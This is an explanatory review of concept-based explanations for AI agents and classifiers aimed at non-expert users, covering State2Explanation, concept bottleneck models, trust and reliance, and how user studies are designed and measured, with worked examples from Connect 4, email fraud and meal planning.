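# Concept-based explanations of AI decisions for end users, and their effect on how well people perform tasks

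## What concept-based explanations are and how they reach users

A concept-based explanation describes an AI system's decision in terms that a person already uses for the task, instead of pixels, weights or numerical values. Researchers develop such explanations mainly for people who use AI systems without being AI experts. The board game Connect 4 gives a compact example. Two players take turns dropping tokens into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four tokens in any direction wins. Suppose the opponent has three in a line and needs only column 6 to finish it. A program that recommends column 6 to a beginner could present the move in any of these ways:

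- The action alone: "Play column 6."
- The action with its numerical value: "Play column 6. Its value is 0.62; the next best move, column 3, has 0.35." (These numbers are invented.)
- A heat map: a picture of the board in which bright colours mark the squares that most affected the program's choice.
- A concept: "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win."

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) gave novice players sentences like the last one and compared these sentences with explanations that gave only the action, or the action and its value. The study did not use heat maps. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used heat maps for a simple strategy game. They told participants, who had never taken an AI course, that the maps showed "where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

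The program in the example is an *agent*, an AI system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. The arrangement of tokens at a given moment is the *state*, and dropping a token into column 6 is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Agents of this kind learn by trial and error over many games. They receive *rewards*, numbers that score what happened (a positive number for a win, for instance), and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Through this process, the agent also learns to estimate the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. This estimate, usually written Q(s, a), is the value in the second version of the explanation. A simple agent takes the action with the highest Q.

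The bare action helps a beginner with this move only. The value shows how strongly the agent prefers column 6 to column 3, but Anderson and colleagues point out that a single number gives no insight into the advantages and disadvantages behind the preference. A heat map would probably highlight the opponent's three tokens, but the beginner would have to work out why they matter. The concept sentence gives a reason that will come up again on other boards.

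A *concept* is a named property of a situation or action that people can understand and that applies across many cases. "Centre dominance" in Connect 4 is an example. Usage varies. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and includes concepts that have no name yet, which it conveys through example chess positions.

A plainly worded explanation can be true of a move without describing what produced it. An agent's values come from the computation that picks the move, but in State2Explanation a separate model selects the explanatory sentence from a set written by experts. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the move.

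The *end user* is the person who does the task with the AI system's help, not the person who builds or debugs the system. Das and colleagues mention doctors who use diagnostic support systems, warehouse managers who depend on robots to move goods, and drivers of partly automated cars. A developer looking for a fault may well prefer the raw values. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an explanation built for debugging will help a researcher but will not help end users judge how far to trust the system. They argue that researchers have to decide on the goal and the audience before they choose a test.

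### From image classifiers to agents

The idea is older than the current methods. In 2009 two groups built systems for recognising faces and animals that first predicted attributes a person could name, then used those to identify the face or animal. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate, as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

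Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, a tool for explaining networks through concepts they were not designed around. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" answer collects striped pictures and random ones. The method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then calculates for what share of zebra pictures a small step in that direction raises the zebra score. The result is one number for zebras in general. Heat maps cannot provide this because each covers a single picture. Someone who sees bright ears on one cat and dim ears on another still does not know how much ears matter to the answer "cat". Kim and colleagues wanted the tool to require little machine-learning expertise, but they had in mind people inspecting a model,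 not people using one to do another task.

Koh and colleagues revived the 2009 approach with modern networks. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In their example, a hypothetical radiologist grades arthritis from a knee x-ray. She can check whether the model found a bone spur, and if it mistook an artefact for one, she can correct that value, which is called an *intervention*, and have the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers on bottleneck models, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Research with actual users has grown much more slowly, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as limited.

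A classifier makes one decision about one input, but the purpose of an agent's move depends on what happens later, so a list of features visible on the board does not explain it. Early work on agents used fairly narrow kinds of concept. In 2017, Hayes and Shah summarised robot policies as logical formulas. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Sreedharan and colleagues that represents each action by its preconditions, effects and cost, in a vocabulary the user supplies. When the user proposes a different sequence of actions, the explanation shows that it would miss the goal, lead to an invalid state or cost more. In one example, a move to the left fails because there is a skull on the left.

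*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 paper, found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, an agent that had learned only by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues later extracted AlphaZero concepts that carry information absent from human games, in order to teach them to grandmasters. They also distinguished static concepts, which a single state can show (a car is on the highway), from dynamic ones, which need a sequence of states. State2Explanation, published the same year as their study, turned goal-related concepts into sentences for novices. Been Kim co-wrote State2Explanation, the AlphaZero teaching study, and the papers that introduced concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models, which may help explain why work on agents borrowed so much from work on images.

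### Teaching, advising and teamwork

What an explanation has to achieve depends on when the user sees it and who acts afterwards.

In teaching, the explanations come first and the user then works alone. Participants in the Connect 4 study played scored games, watched a well-trained agent play with explanations beside its moves, and then played scored games again without help. Their play in these later games is the measure. Experts can also be learners. Schut and colleagues gave chess grandmasters positions to solve before and after they saw AlphaZero's choices. The lesson can also be about something other than the task itself. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people study a robot's policy through demonstrations instead of named concepts.

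In advising, the user sees a recommendation with an explanation and makes the decision. In one of their two studies, Bogani and colleagues showed people photographs of sparrows and asked which of two species each bird belonged to. Some participants saw the model's answer with six boxes, one per concept ("striped chest", "white throat" and so on), coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. They then gave the final answer themselves. The researchers chose items so that the model was wrong on two out of ten, because if the advice were always right, they could not distinguish people who copied it from people who weighed each recommendation. They also gave no feedback on correct answers, partly to stop people learning from one item to the next, which is the aim of a teaching study but would have made this comparison harder to interpret.

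When an agent and a user work as a team, they act at the same time and the agent explains its own actions. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) uses Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook and serve soup in a shared kitchen. One part of the agent's policy picks a subtask and another part picks the movements that carry it out. The explanations report the subtask, at the level of "I'm getting an onion" rather than "moving south three tiles". Strictly speaking, this gives no reason for the action, but it may be what the user needs to choose what to do in the meantime, such as fetching a dish.

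Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people build a house with an agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent could collect and craft materials, but only the human could build. Paleja and colleagues distinguish this from systems that merely recommend and from studies in which a person watches an agent play, because a teammate must learn to understand the agent while doing the task. Reading an explanation takes time away from building. The natural measure is how fast the pair finishes or what they score together.

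The boundaries are not fixed. Gyevnar and Towers treat advising as a form of teaming, which they call "support", alongside cooperation and oversight, where a person observes or instructs the agent. The distinction matters most when someone wants to apply a finding from one setting to another. An explanation that improves a person's later play may be far too long to follow while working with an agent in a shared kitchen, and a running commentary that works well during a task may teach the person nothing.

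### Trust and reliance

Researchers want to know both what users think of a system's advice and what they do with it. For example, an email program might advise an office worker by labeling each message legitimate or fraudulent.

*Trust* is her attitude towards the program, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. At the end of the week, she rates the program's dependability six out of seven.

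*Reliance* is what she does with its advice. The program labels a message fraudulent, and she deletes it.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a user deletes a forged invoice that a program has flagged, but keeps a genuine reminder from a supplier that it has flagged by mistake.

*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong. The program labels a forged invoice legitimate, and she pays it.

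The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is under-reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), held that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. But trust does not determine reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and a worker with no alternative may use a program she distrusts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a person will rely on the system.

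Appropriate reliance is the least settled of these terms. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the definition above as a common one but notes that the literature has not defined the idea well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour a stricter definition, under which the user must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The office worker who obeys every label from a program that is right 95 times in 100 will usually do well, but under the stricter definition she is complying with the program rather than relying on it appropriately.

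### How a user experiment works

Most studies of these questions are *between-subjects* experiments, in which each participant sees one version of the system, called a *condition*, and the researchers compare groups. They assign participants to conditions at random so that skill, age and patience spread roughly evenly across the groups. In a *within-subjects* design, every participant sees every version. Paleja and colleagues used this design in one of their experiments, showing the versions in random order. It needs fewer people but works poorly for studying teaching, because what participants learn from the first explanation carries over to the second.

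A *control condition* is a group that follows the same procedure without the thing being tested. People tend to improve at Connect 4 by playing it, so better scores after the explanations wouldn't be enough to show that the explanations helped. The control group in that study watched the same expert agent without explanations. If the other groups improve more, neither practice nor watching good play can explain the difference.

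Bogani and colleagues used one control group with no AI support and another with *label-only support*, in which users see the AI's answer without an explanation. If users given concept-based explanations do better than the unsupported group, the gain could come entirely from seeing the answer, so only the comparison with the label-only group isolates the effect of the concepts.

Random groups always differ a little, so researchers use a *significance test* to check whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had equal effects. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Some, including Anderson and colleagues, call values between 0.05 and 0.1 marginally significant.

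Comparing several pairs of conditions raises the risk of a false positive. Four conditions make six pairs. If the six tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Many studies also run an analysis of variance, a single test of whether the groups differ at all, before comparing pairs.

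An explanation may have made a difference even if the p-value is above 0.05. With 15 people in each condition, as in the Connect 4 study, a moderate benefit can easily fail to reach statistical significance. With thousands of participants, even a benefit too small for any user to notice can be significant, so readers need to consider the size of a difference as well as its p-value.

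## Choosing the concepts

Someone has to choose which concepts a system may use before it can explain a decision with them. Das and colleagues proposed three requirements for these concepts in tasks where an agent pursues a goal, and illustrated the requirements with chess.

### Three requirements

A concept should come from human knowledge of the task. A chess agent may choose a move because it has a higher Q-value, but that is not a valid concept because chess players do not think in Q-values. An expert might describe the same move as "capturing a queen", which is valid. This requirement would exclude the unnamed AlphaZero ideas that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters, at least until someone named them.

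A concept should also relate to the goal. Any player can check "knight in A4", but that fact alone doesn't show whether the knight is useful there. "King safety" relates to the goal because the game ends with checkmate. The relation can be negative, as when a move exposes the player's own king.

The third requirement is that a concept should apply to many combinations of state and action. In chess, "checkmate" meets this requirement, but a description of where every piece stands does not, because it fits only one position.

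Each requirement excludes concepts that meet the other two. "Knight in A4" is ordinary chess vocabulary and recurs in many games, but it fails because it has no link to the goal of winning. "Higher Q-value" also recurs and does concern winning, so it fails only because it is not ordinary chess vocabulary. "King safety" meets all three requirements.

For Connect 4, Das and colleagues chose five concepts: a move wins, blocks an opponent's win, provides centre dominance, makes three in a row, or makes three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. They explained every other move as "a generic move not tied to a particular strategy". They collected and labelled 327,638 moves from a well-trained agent, and 160,242 of them (49 per cent) fitted none of the five concepts.

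Some of those moves may have been neutral, but others probably prepared a later benefit. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover such moves, for example a pawn advance that makes it possible to capture a rook two moves afterwards. This is a serious gap for beginners, who can often see an immediate threat but not a plan. Das and colleagues do allow a concept to describe a series of actions when a single action means little, such as the many small motor commands in a robot's "rotate wrist". The subtasks that Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking agent announces also cover a series of actions.

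The requirements also do not guarantee that a concept separates the recommended action from the alternatives. Das and colleagues ran a second study with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. Their concepts included moving closer to the centre, reducing speed and reducing tilt. All three meet the requirements, but they appear in every explanation listed except the one for the landing itself, whether the advice is to fire the main engine, fire a side engine or do nothing. A player can learn from them what matters in the game, but not why the recommended action is right at that moment. Das and colleagues dealt with this by trimming the list of concepts when displaying an explanation.

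### Preconditions and costs

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) instead allows a concept to be any true-or-false fact about the state that the user considers relevant, such as "skull on the left". By the standard of Das and colleagues, such a fact is no better than "Knight in A4". The link to the goal comes from a rule that the system learns about the fact, such as that the skull blocks a move to the left.

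The user supplies the concepts, with examples of states where each one does and does not hold. The system uses these examples to train a classifier for each concept. The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the system runs it in a simulator. If an action fails, the system looks for a missing *precondition*, a fact that must hold for the action to work.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. In their version the player has to turn on a switch before pushing. Suppose the user's plan pushes the box with the switch off. The search would go like this:

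1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the push failed. The list might contain "switch on", "wall on the left" and "box above".
2. Take random walks from states in the two plans and collect states in which the push works.
3. Cross out any concept that is absent from one of these states. If a push works with no wall on the left, a wall on the left cannot be a precondition.
4. Report a concept that survives. If none does, report that the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

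Because classifiers make mistakes, the full method keeps a probability for each candidate instead of ruling it out at once. With a perfect classifier, each successful push in which the concept is present multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/p, where p is the share of all states in which the concept holds. If the odds start even, five such pushes raise them to 32 to 1 for a concept that holds in half of all states, but only to 1.3 to 1 for one that holds in 95 per cent of them, because it would nearly always have been present anyway. In tests on the platform video game Montezuma's Revenge, the method always found the right precondition, but in one case it assigned a probability of only 0.51 because the concept was so common.

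If the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that explain the higher cost. It samples states where a given set of concepts holds and finds the lowest cost of an action among them, which supports a statement of the form "this action costs at least k here". It then searches for a small set of concepts for which these minimum costs, added up over the user's plan, exceed the total cost of the agent's plan. In one example, the agent's plan costs 20, and attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

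Sreedharan and colleagues then ran studies with 100 students. In the first, 20 participants saw a plan that failed and chose between an explanation that named the missing precondition and one that gave only the failed action and where it failed. Nineteen chose the precondition. Another 20 compared an explanation of costs through concepts with a plain list of what each action cost. According to the appendix, 14 of them preferred the concepts, but the main results table gives 16. Sreedharan and colleagues call the preference statistically significant, which is true for 16 of 20 in a two-sided binomial test (p ≈ 0.01) but not for 14 of 20 (p ≈ 0.12). Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they had chosen at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

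The other study measured performance in the Sokoban game with the switch. Participants had three minutes to finish, with a bonus for the fastest. Whenever they tried to push with the switch off, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing, while the other saw a heat map, also called a saliency map, whose highlighted area always included the switch. Sreedharan and colleagues excluded 12 of 60 responses because the participants had not reported looking at the explanation.

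| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.78 seconds | 35.87 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds | 52.64 |

Both differences were large and significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps), but the first explanation gave the rule that the player had broken, whereas the second showed a region from which the player had to guess it. There was also no group without explanations. The result is good evidence that naming a hidden rule helps people who have just broken it. It is weaker evidence about concepts in general, and it does not show that preconditions teach strategy, since a player can know every legal move and still play badly.

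### Where the concepts come from

Knab and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose concepts. Developers can name the concepts first and then train a model to detect them, or they can find patterns in the data and name them afterwards.

Writing rules over the state is the easiest way to follow the first order where the task allows it. In Connect 4, "blocks an opponent's win" corresponds to an exact pattern of tokens, so a program can label hundreds of thousands of moves and check every label. Das and colleagues took their Connect 4 concepts from published strategy and their Lunar Lander concepts from the game's existing reward function. This approach requires somebody to be able to write the rule, which is easy for a token grid but may be impossible for a robot in a kitchen.

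Where no one can, Das and colleagues suggest expert commentary, crowdsourcing, or think-aloud sessions, in which people voice their reasoning as they work. Commentary has to exist already, and they found no such dataset for either of their games. The other two methods produce raw phrases that researchers have to sort. In Sreedharan and colleagues' Sokoban survey, for example, six people supplied 25 distinct concepts for one version of the game, and seven supplied 38 for another. The researchers merged duplicates, set aside answers that described strategies, dropped some they could not understand, and wrote a script to find examples of each of the rest. They ended up using 18 and 32 concepts, respectively. They warn that collecting every concept from a single user may be taxing, and propose shared databases for each field.

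Language models can write a list of concepts in minutes, but people still have to check it. For *Language in a Bottle* (2022), 477 crowd workers judged how factual the machine-written concepts were and how well they matched images. Each concept received three judgements, and the work cost $2,100 in total. Knab and colleagues add that also using pretrained models to detect the concepts may only replace dependence on human labels with dependence on the model.

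The second approach needs no list of concepts in advance, but it can produce hundreds or thousands of patterns. The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes features from inside a trained network, names them, and labels some of the images for each concept. A new layer then learns from these labels instead of using the raw features directly, because it is hard to verify that a raw feature matches its name.

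Many researchers use a dataset that already has concept labels, but the choice of dataset can change the explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier twice by the same method, using labels from two different image collections. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. A user would take either list for a fact about the classifier, although much of it reflects which pictures somebody had labelled.

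### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle. The methods they examined used vocabularies of 112 to 1,197 concepts. They recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw example photographs instead. For each of ten photographs, participants in the concept groups marked every concept as present or absent. They then saw scores for four possible scenes, calculated from their marks, and guessed which scene the model had predicted.

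| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When given more concepts, participants took longer and made more oversights, and their guesses did not improve. Even with eight concepts, participants did little better than those who had only looked at examples.

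The limit of 32 comes from a separate question. Participants saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation would account for with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the version they preferred. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. So 32 is roughly the most that people will accept when they know that a shorter list is less accurate, though they don't use that many well, since recognition had already dropped by 16. The true limit could also be 40 or 50, because participants were offered nothing between 32 and 64. Bogani and colleagues cite this work for their decision to use six concepts, while the human study in *Clarity* (2026) showed participants up to 70.

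The figure applies to the concepts a person has to judge in a single case. A system can have a larger vocabulary if each explanation uses only a few of its concepts. The Connect 4 sentences never contain more than two concepts. But a short list can leave out something the decision depends on. Knab and colleagues call a set of concepts *complete* if it contains all the information needed for the answer, and they describe balancing completeness with readability as an unsolved problem.

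### Concepts that are harder than the answer

An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the model recognises the bed and infers the room. To check whether this was plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple detectors for each concept and compared their performance with the classifier's performance on scenes. They used average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks pictures that contain something above those that do not, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common items were comparable.

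The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. The gap was wider on a standard set of bird photographs, with 2.3 per cent for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9 per cent for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and all five concepts used to explain it scored lower: toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1 and screen door 9.6. A model that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably does not use bathtubs to identify bathrooms.

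Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer. They consider this necessary but not sufficient, because a model may not use a concept even if it could easily have learned it. This requirement matters less for a board game, where a rule detects the concept perfectly and the concern is whether the player can spot it.

### Agreement as a test of clarity

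A concept is of little use if people cannot tell when it applies. Researchers can test this by having two people label the same cases separately, using the same definition, and comparing their labels. The raw percentage of matches is misleading for rare concepts. Suppose two annotators label 100 Connect 4 moves for centre dominance. Each finds it in 10 moves, but only 5 of those moves are the same. Their labels still match on 90 moves, because there are 85 that neither of them marked.

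*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned the same number of labels at random. In the example pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An average can hide one very poor definition, so it makes sense to calculate kappa for each concept separately. *Eigenmood Space* (2026), a study of psychological themes in Persian poetry, does this. Even kappa becomes unstable when a concept is very rare.

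People can also agree on when an abstract concept applies. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), annotators worked from written definitions of "ambition" and "envy" and marked doubtful cases as borderline. For both concepts, they scored 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people. Researchers conventionally describe that score as substantial agreement. So a concept such as "time pressure" in an email, which Bogani and colleagues used, need not be vaguer than a bird's white throat, but it needs a more careful definition.

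Low agreement can also have causes that clearer concept definitions would not fix. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the bird photographs that most work on concept bottleneck models uses. Only one crowd worker labelled each photograph, so agreement between workers cannot be calculated. Researchers usually replace these labels with a majority vote for the whole species, and the two sets match on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Counting only the labels the worker was certain of raised this to just 84 per cent. In some mismatches the bird's pose hid the feature, but in about 65 per cent the worker had seen a feature that the species label marked as absent, for example because only one sex has it.

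High agreement between annotators does not guarantee that a concept is clear or useful to users. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) treats a high kappa as a sign of unambiguous definitions, but its annotators were language models, which may share a reading that ordinary users do not. Annotators can also agree on a concept that does not help users, such as "Knight in A4" in chess.

### A worked example: what to cook tonight

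Imagine an app that recommends a dish every evening to a household that wants to throw away as little food as possible by the end of the week. It knows what is in the kitchen from scanned packets. The designers start with eight candidate concepts:

- has the highest predicted score
- contains spinach
- is healthy
- uses Tuesday's half tin of tomatoes and Thursday's rice
- uses food that is about to go off
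- uses a packet that is already open
- needs an ingredient that is not in the house
- leaves something that a later meal needs

The predicted score is the first concept to remove, because nobody uses it when cooking. "Contains spinach" and "is healthy" can also be removed because they do not relate to the goal. Health may be a good reason to choose a dish, but the app does not plan for it. If the household cares about health, the designers should change the goal before they change the explanations. The concept about tomatoes and rice applies only to a single evening, and "uses a packet that is already open" covers the same idea more generally.

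"Needs an ingredient that is not in the house" is a precondition. It will rarely explain why the app chose a dish, but it answers "Why not curry?" The last candidate concerns a benefit that comes days later, a kind of benefit that Das and colleagues' definition leaves out. The designers can keep it only if the app can check its plan for the whole week, because it cannot tell whether the concept is true from tonight's dish and the contents of the fridge alone.

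That leaves four concepts, few enough for anyone to learn. The designers consider detecting "about to go off" from photographs of the fridge, but decide to use the printed dates because wilting leaves are hard to recognise in a picture, probably harder than choosing a reasonable dish from the list of packets.

Then two members of the household label 40 suggested dishes for "uses food that is about to go off". One says yes to 20 dishes and the other to 16, and they both say yes to 12. They agree on 28 of the 40, where chance would give 20, so kappa is 0.4. One of them counts any food that looks limp, and the other goes by the date on the packet. The designers change the wording to "uses food with a use-by date of today or tomorrow". On 40 new dishes, each says yes to 18, including 17 that they both chose, and kappa rises to 0.9.

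The designers also check for the problem that appeared in Lunar Lander. If every possible dish one evening would use an open packet, that concept does not help anyone choose, so the app should leave it out and write, "Cook the spinach pasta because it uses food with a use-by date of today or tomorrow."

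## Linking the concepts to the AI's decisions

The household in the last example has its list of concepts, but the app must still pick the right ones each evening. It could choose a dish first and then attach concepts to that choice, as State2Explanation (S2E) does with an agent's moves. Or it could use the concepts to compute the choice, as a concept bottleneck model does.

### How State2Explanation picks a sentence

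Das and colleagues trained S2E for Connect 4 on the moves they had collected from their agent. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Use the rules for the five concepts to label each move with the set that fits it. A move in the middle column that stops a fourth token, for example, gets the set "blocks a win, centre dominance".
2. Turn each set into a sentence with a fixed template, such as "because it provides center dominance and blocks the opponent from a win". Nine sets occur, counting the empty one, so there are nine templates. The action itself ("Play column 4") goes in front.
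3. Pair every move with its own sentence and with each of the eight others. This gives 327,638 matched pairs and 2,621,104 mismatched pairs.
4. Train two *encoders*, networks that turn their input into a short list of numbers, or *vector*. One encoder takes the boards before and after the move, with a note of which player moved and whether the game is over. The other takes the sentence. Both produce 16 numbers, so a program can measure the distance between a move and a sentence.
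5. To explain a new move, compute its vector and show the sentence with the nearest vector.

Training adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖sᵢ − eᵢ‖ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of pairs, sᵢ is the vector of the move, eᵢ is the vector of the sentence, and ‖sᵢ − eᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The target yᵢ is 0 for a matched pair and 1 for a mismatched one. Das and colleagues describe the training as maximising the distance in mismatched pairs, but the formula's optimum for those pairs is a distance of exactly 1, so a mismatched pair at distance 2 is penalised as much as one at distance 0.

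In an invented example with vectors of two numbers instead of 16, a move that blocks an opponent's win has the vector (0.2, 0.9).

| Sentence | Vector | Distance from the move | Target y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the opponent from a win | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Creates a three-in-a-row | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.76 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Provides centre dominance | (0.3, 0.0) | 0.91 | 1 | 0.01 |

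The first distance, √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, is the smallest, so S2E shows the sentence about blocking. The loss over these three pairs is about 0.03, and further training would mostly push the three-in-a-row sentence away from the move.

S2E retrieved the right sentence almost 100 per cent of the time in Lunar Lander and for 88 per cent of moves in Connect 4, where a system that always answered "generic move" would be right about 49 per cent of the time. The encoders had most trouble with moves that block a win and moves that make a three-in-a-row the opponent has already blocked. Das and colleagues suspect that these moves occur on more varied boards. Errors about blocking matter in a teaching tool because a beginner who misses a block loses the game.

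The rules from step 1 would have given the right sentence every time, so for a user of these two games the encoders only add errors. The encoders would be useful in a task where people can label a sample of cases by hand but nobody can write a rule for the rest. Das and colleagues did not test such a task. Few projects could label 300,000 cases by hand, and the paper lists learning from small datasets as future work.

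Das and colleagues also used the same model to train the agent, an idea loosely based on the protégé effect, in which people learn material better by explaining it to someone else. They used *reward shaping*, which adds rewards during a game so that the agent does not have to learn from the final result alone. The agent earned 10 points when the retrieved sentence mentioned a win, 5 for a block, and 1 each for a three-in-a-row or centre dominance. In Connect 4 it reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without the extra rewards, though a figure caption gives the reduction as 200 steps. It learned about as fast as an agent whose extra rewards came from the exact rules, even though 13.9 per cent of the retrievals during training were wrong. In Lunar Lander it matched an agent trained with an expert's reward function, but this result is weaker because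 both the concepts and the size of the rewards came from that same function.

### How a concept bottleneck model computes an answer

Koh and colleagues describe a concept bottleneck model in two steps. The first, c = g(x), turns the input x into concept values c, and the second, y = f(c), turns those values into the answer y. They build the model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit's output towards the label for its concept.

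The office worker's email program, which flags fraudulent messages, might use six concepts, with f as a weighted sum. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Value from g | Weight in f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link does not match the sender | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.40 |
| Time pressure | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Request for payment | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Unknown sender | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
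| Greets the reader by name | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.90 |
| Mentions an existing order | 0.7 | −3.0 | −2.10 |

The products add up to 1.85. Adding a constant of −0.8 gives 1.05, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−1.05) converts to a 74 per cent probability of fraud. The products also serve as the explanation. The link contributed most to the warning, and the order counted most against it.

The worker looks at the link and recognises the supplier's payment service, so she sets that concept to 0. The program leaves the other five values alone and applies f again, which gives a total of −1.35 and a probability of 21 per cent. The label changes to "legitimate". She could also make this change just to learn that the program would not have flagged the message without the suspicious link.

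An intervention changes only a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee swollen because of arthritis. Correcting the model's value for swelling may well make its arthritis grade more accurate, but treating the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions. *Independent* training trains f on the true concept labels rather than g's output. *Sequential* training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, including the mistakes. *Joint* training fits both at once and minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The designer chooses λ, and with a small λ the concept values can differ more from their labels if that improves the answer.

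They tested all three models on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 bird photographs with 112. On the x-rays, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level grade, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network named the wrong species for 17.5 per cent of photographs, the joint model for 19.9 per cent and the independent model for 24.0 per cent. The joint model therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the independent model lost on the birds, but it did so with a λ of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the x-rays, which left its concept values loosely constrained.

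### Policies that act through concepts

The same design works for agents if f chooses an action instead of a class. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained models of this kind, called *concept policy models*, for a game of tag in which one team of robots defends a spot on the floor and another tries to reach it. Each defender first predicts five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is within range, which strategy the attackers are following, which attacker to pursue, and the direction and distance of each attacker. It then uses these predictions to choose an action.

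The "hard" version of the policy uses only concepts, while the "soft" version has fewer concepts and adds a *residual*, a group of unnamed units that pass other information to the action. The hard version won 83 per cent of simulated games with two robots on each side, compared with 51 per cent for the soft version and 19 per cent for a policy without concepts.

When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the policies to real robots, the hard version's win rate fell to 25 per cent because its concept predictions became unreliable. They then had a program overwrite wrong concept values with the true ones at every step. This is what happened:

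| Concepts the program corrected | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Range, strategy, target | 20% |
| Direction, distance | 80% |
| All except strategy | 60% |
| All five | 95% |

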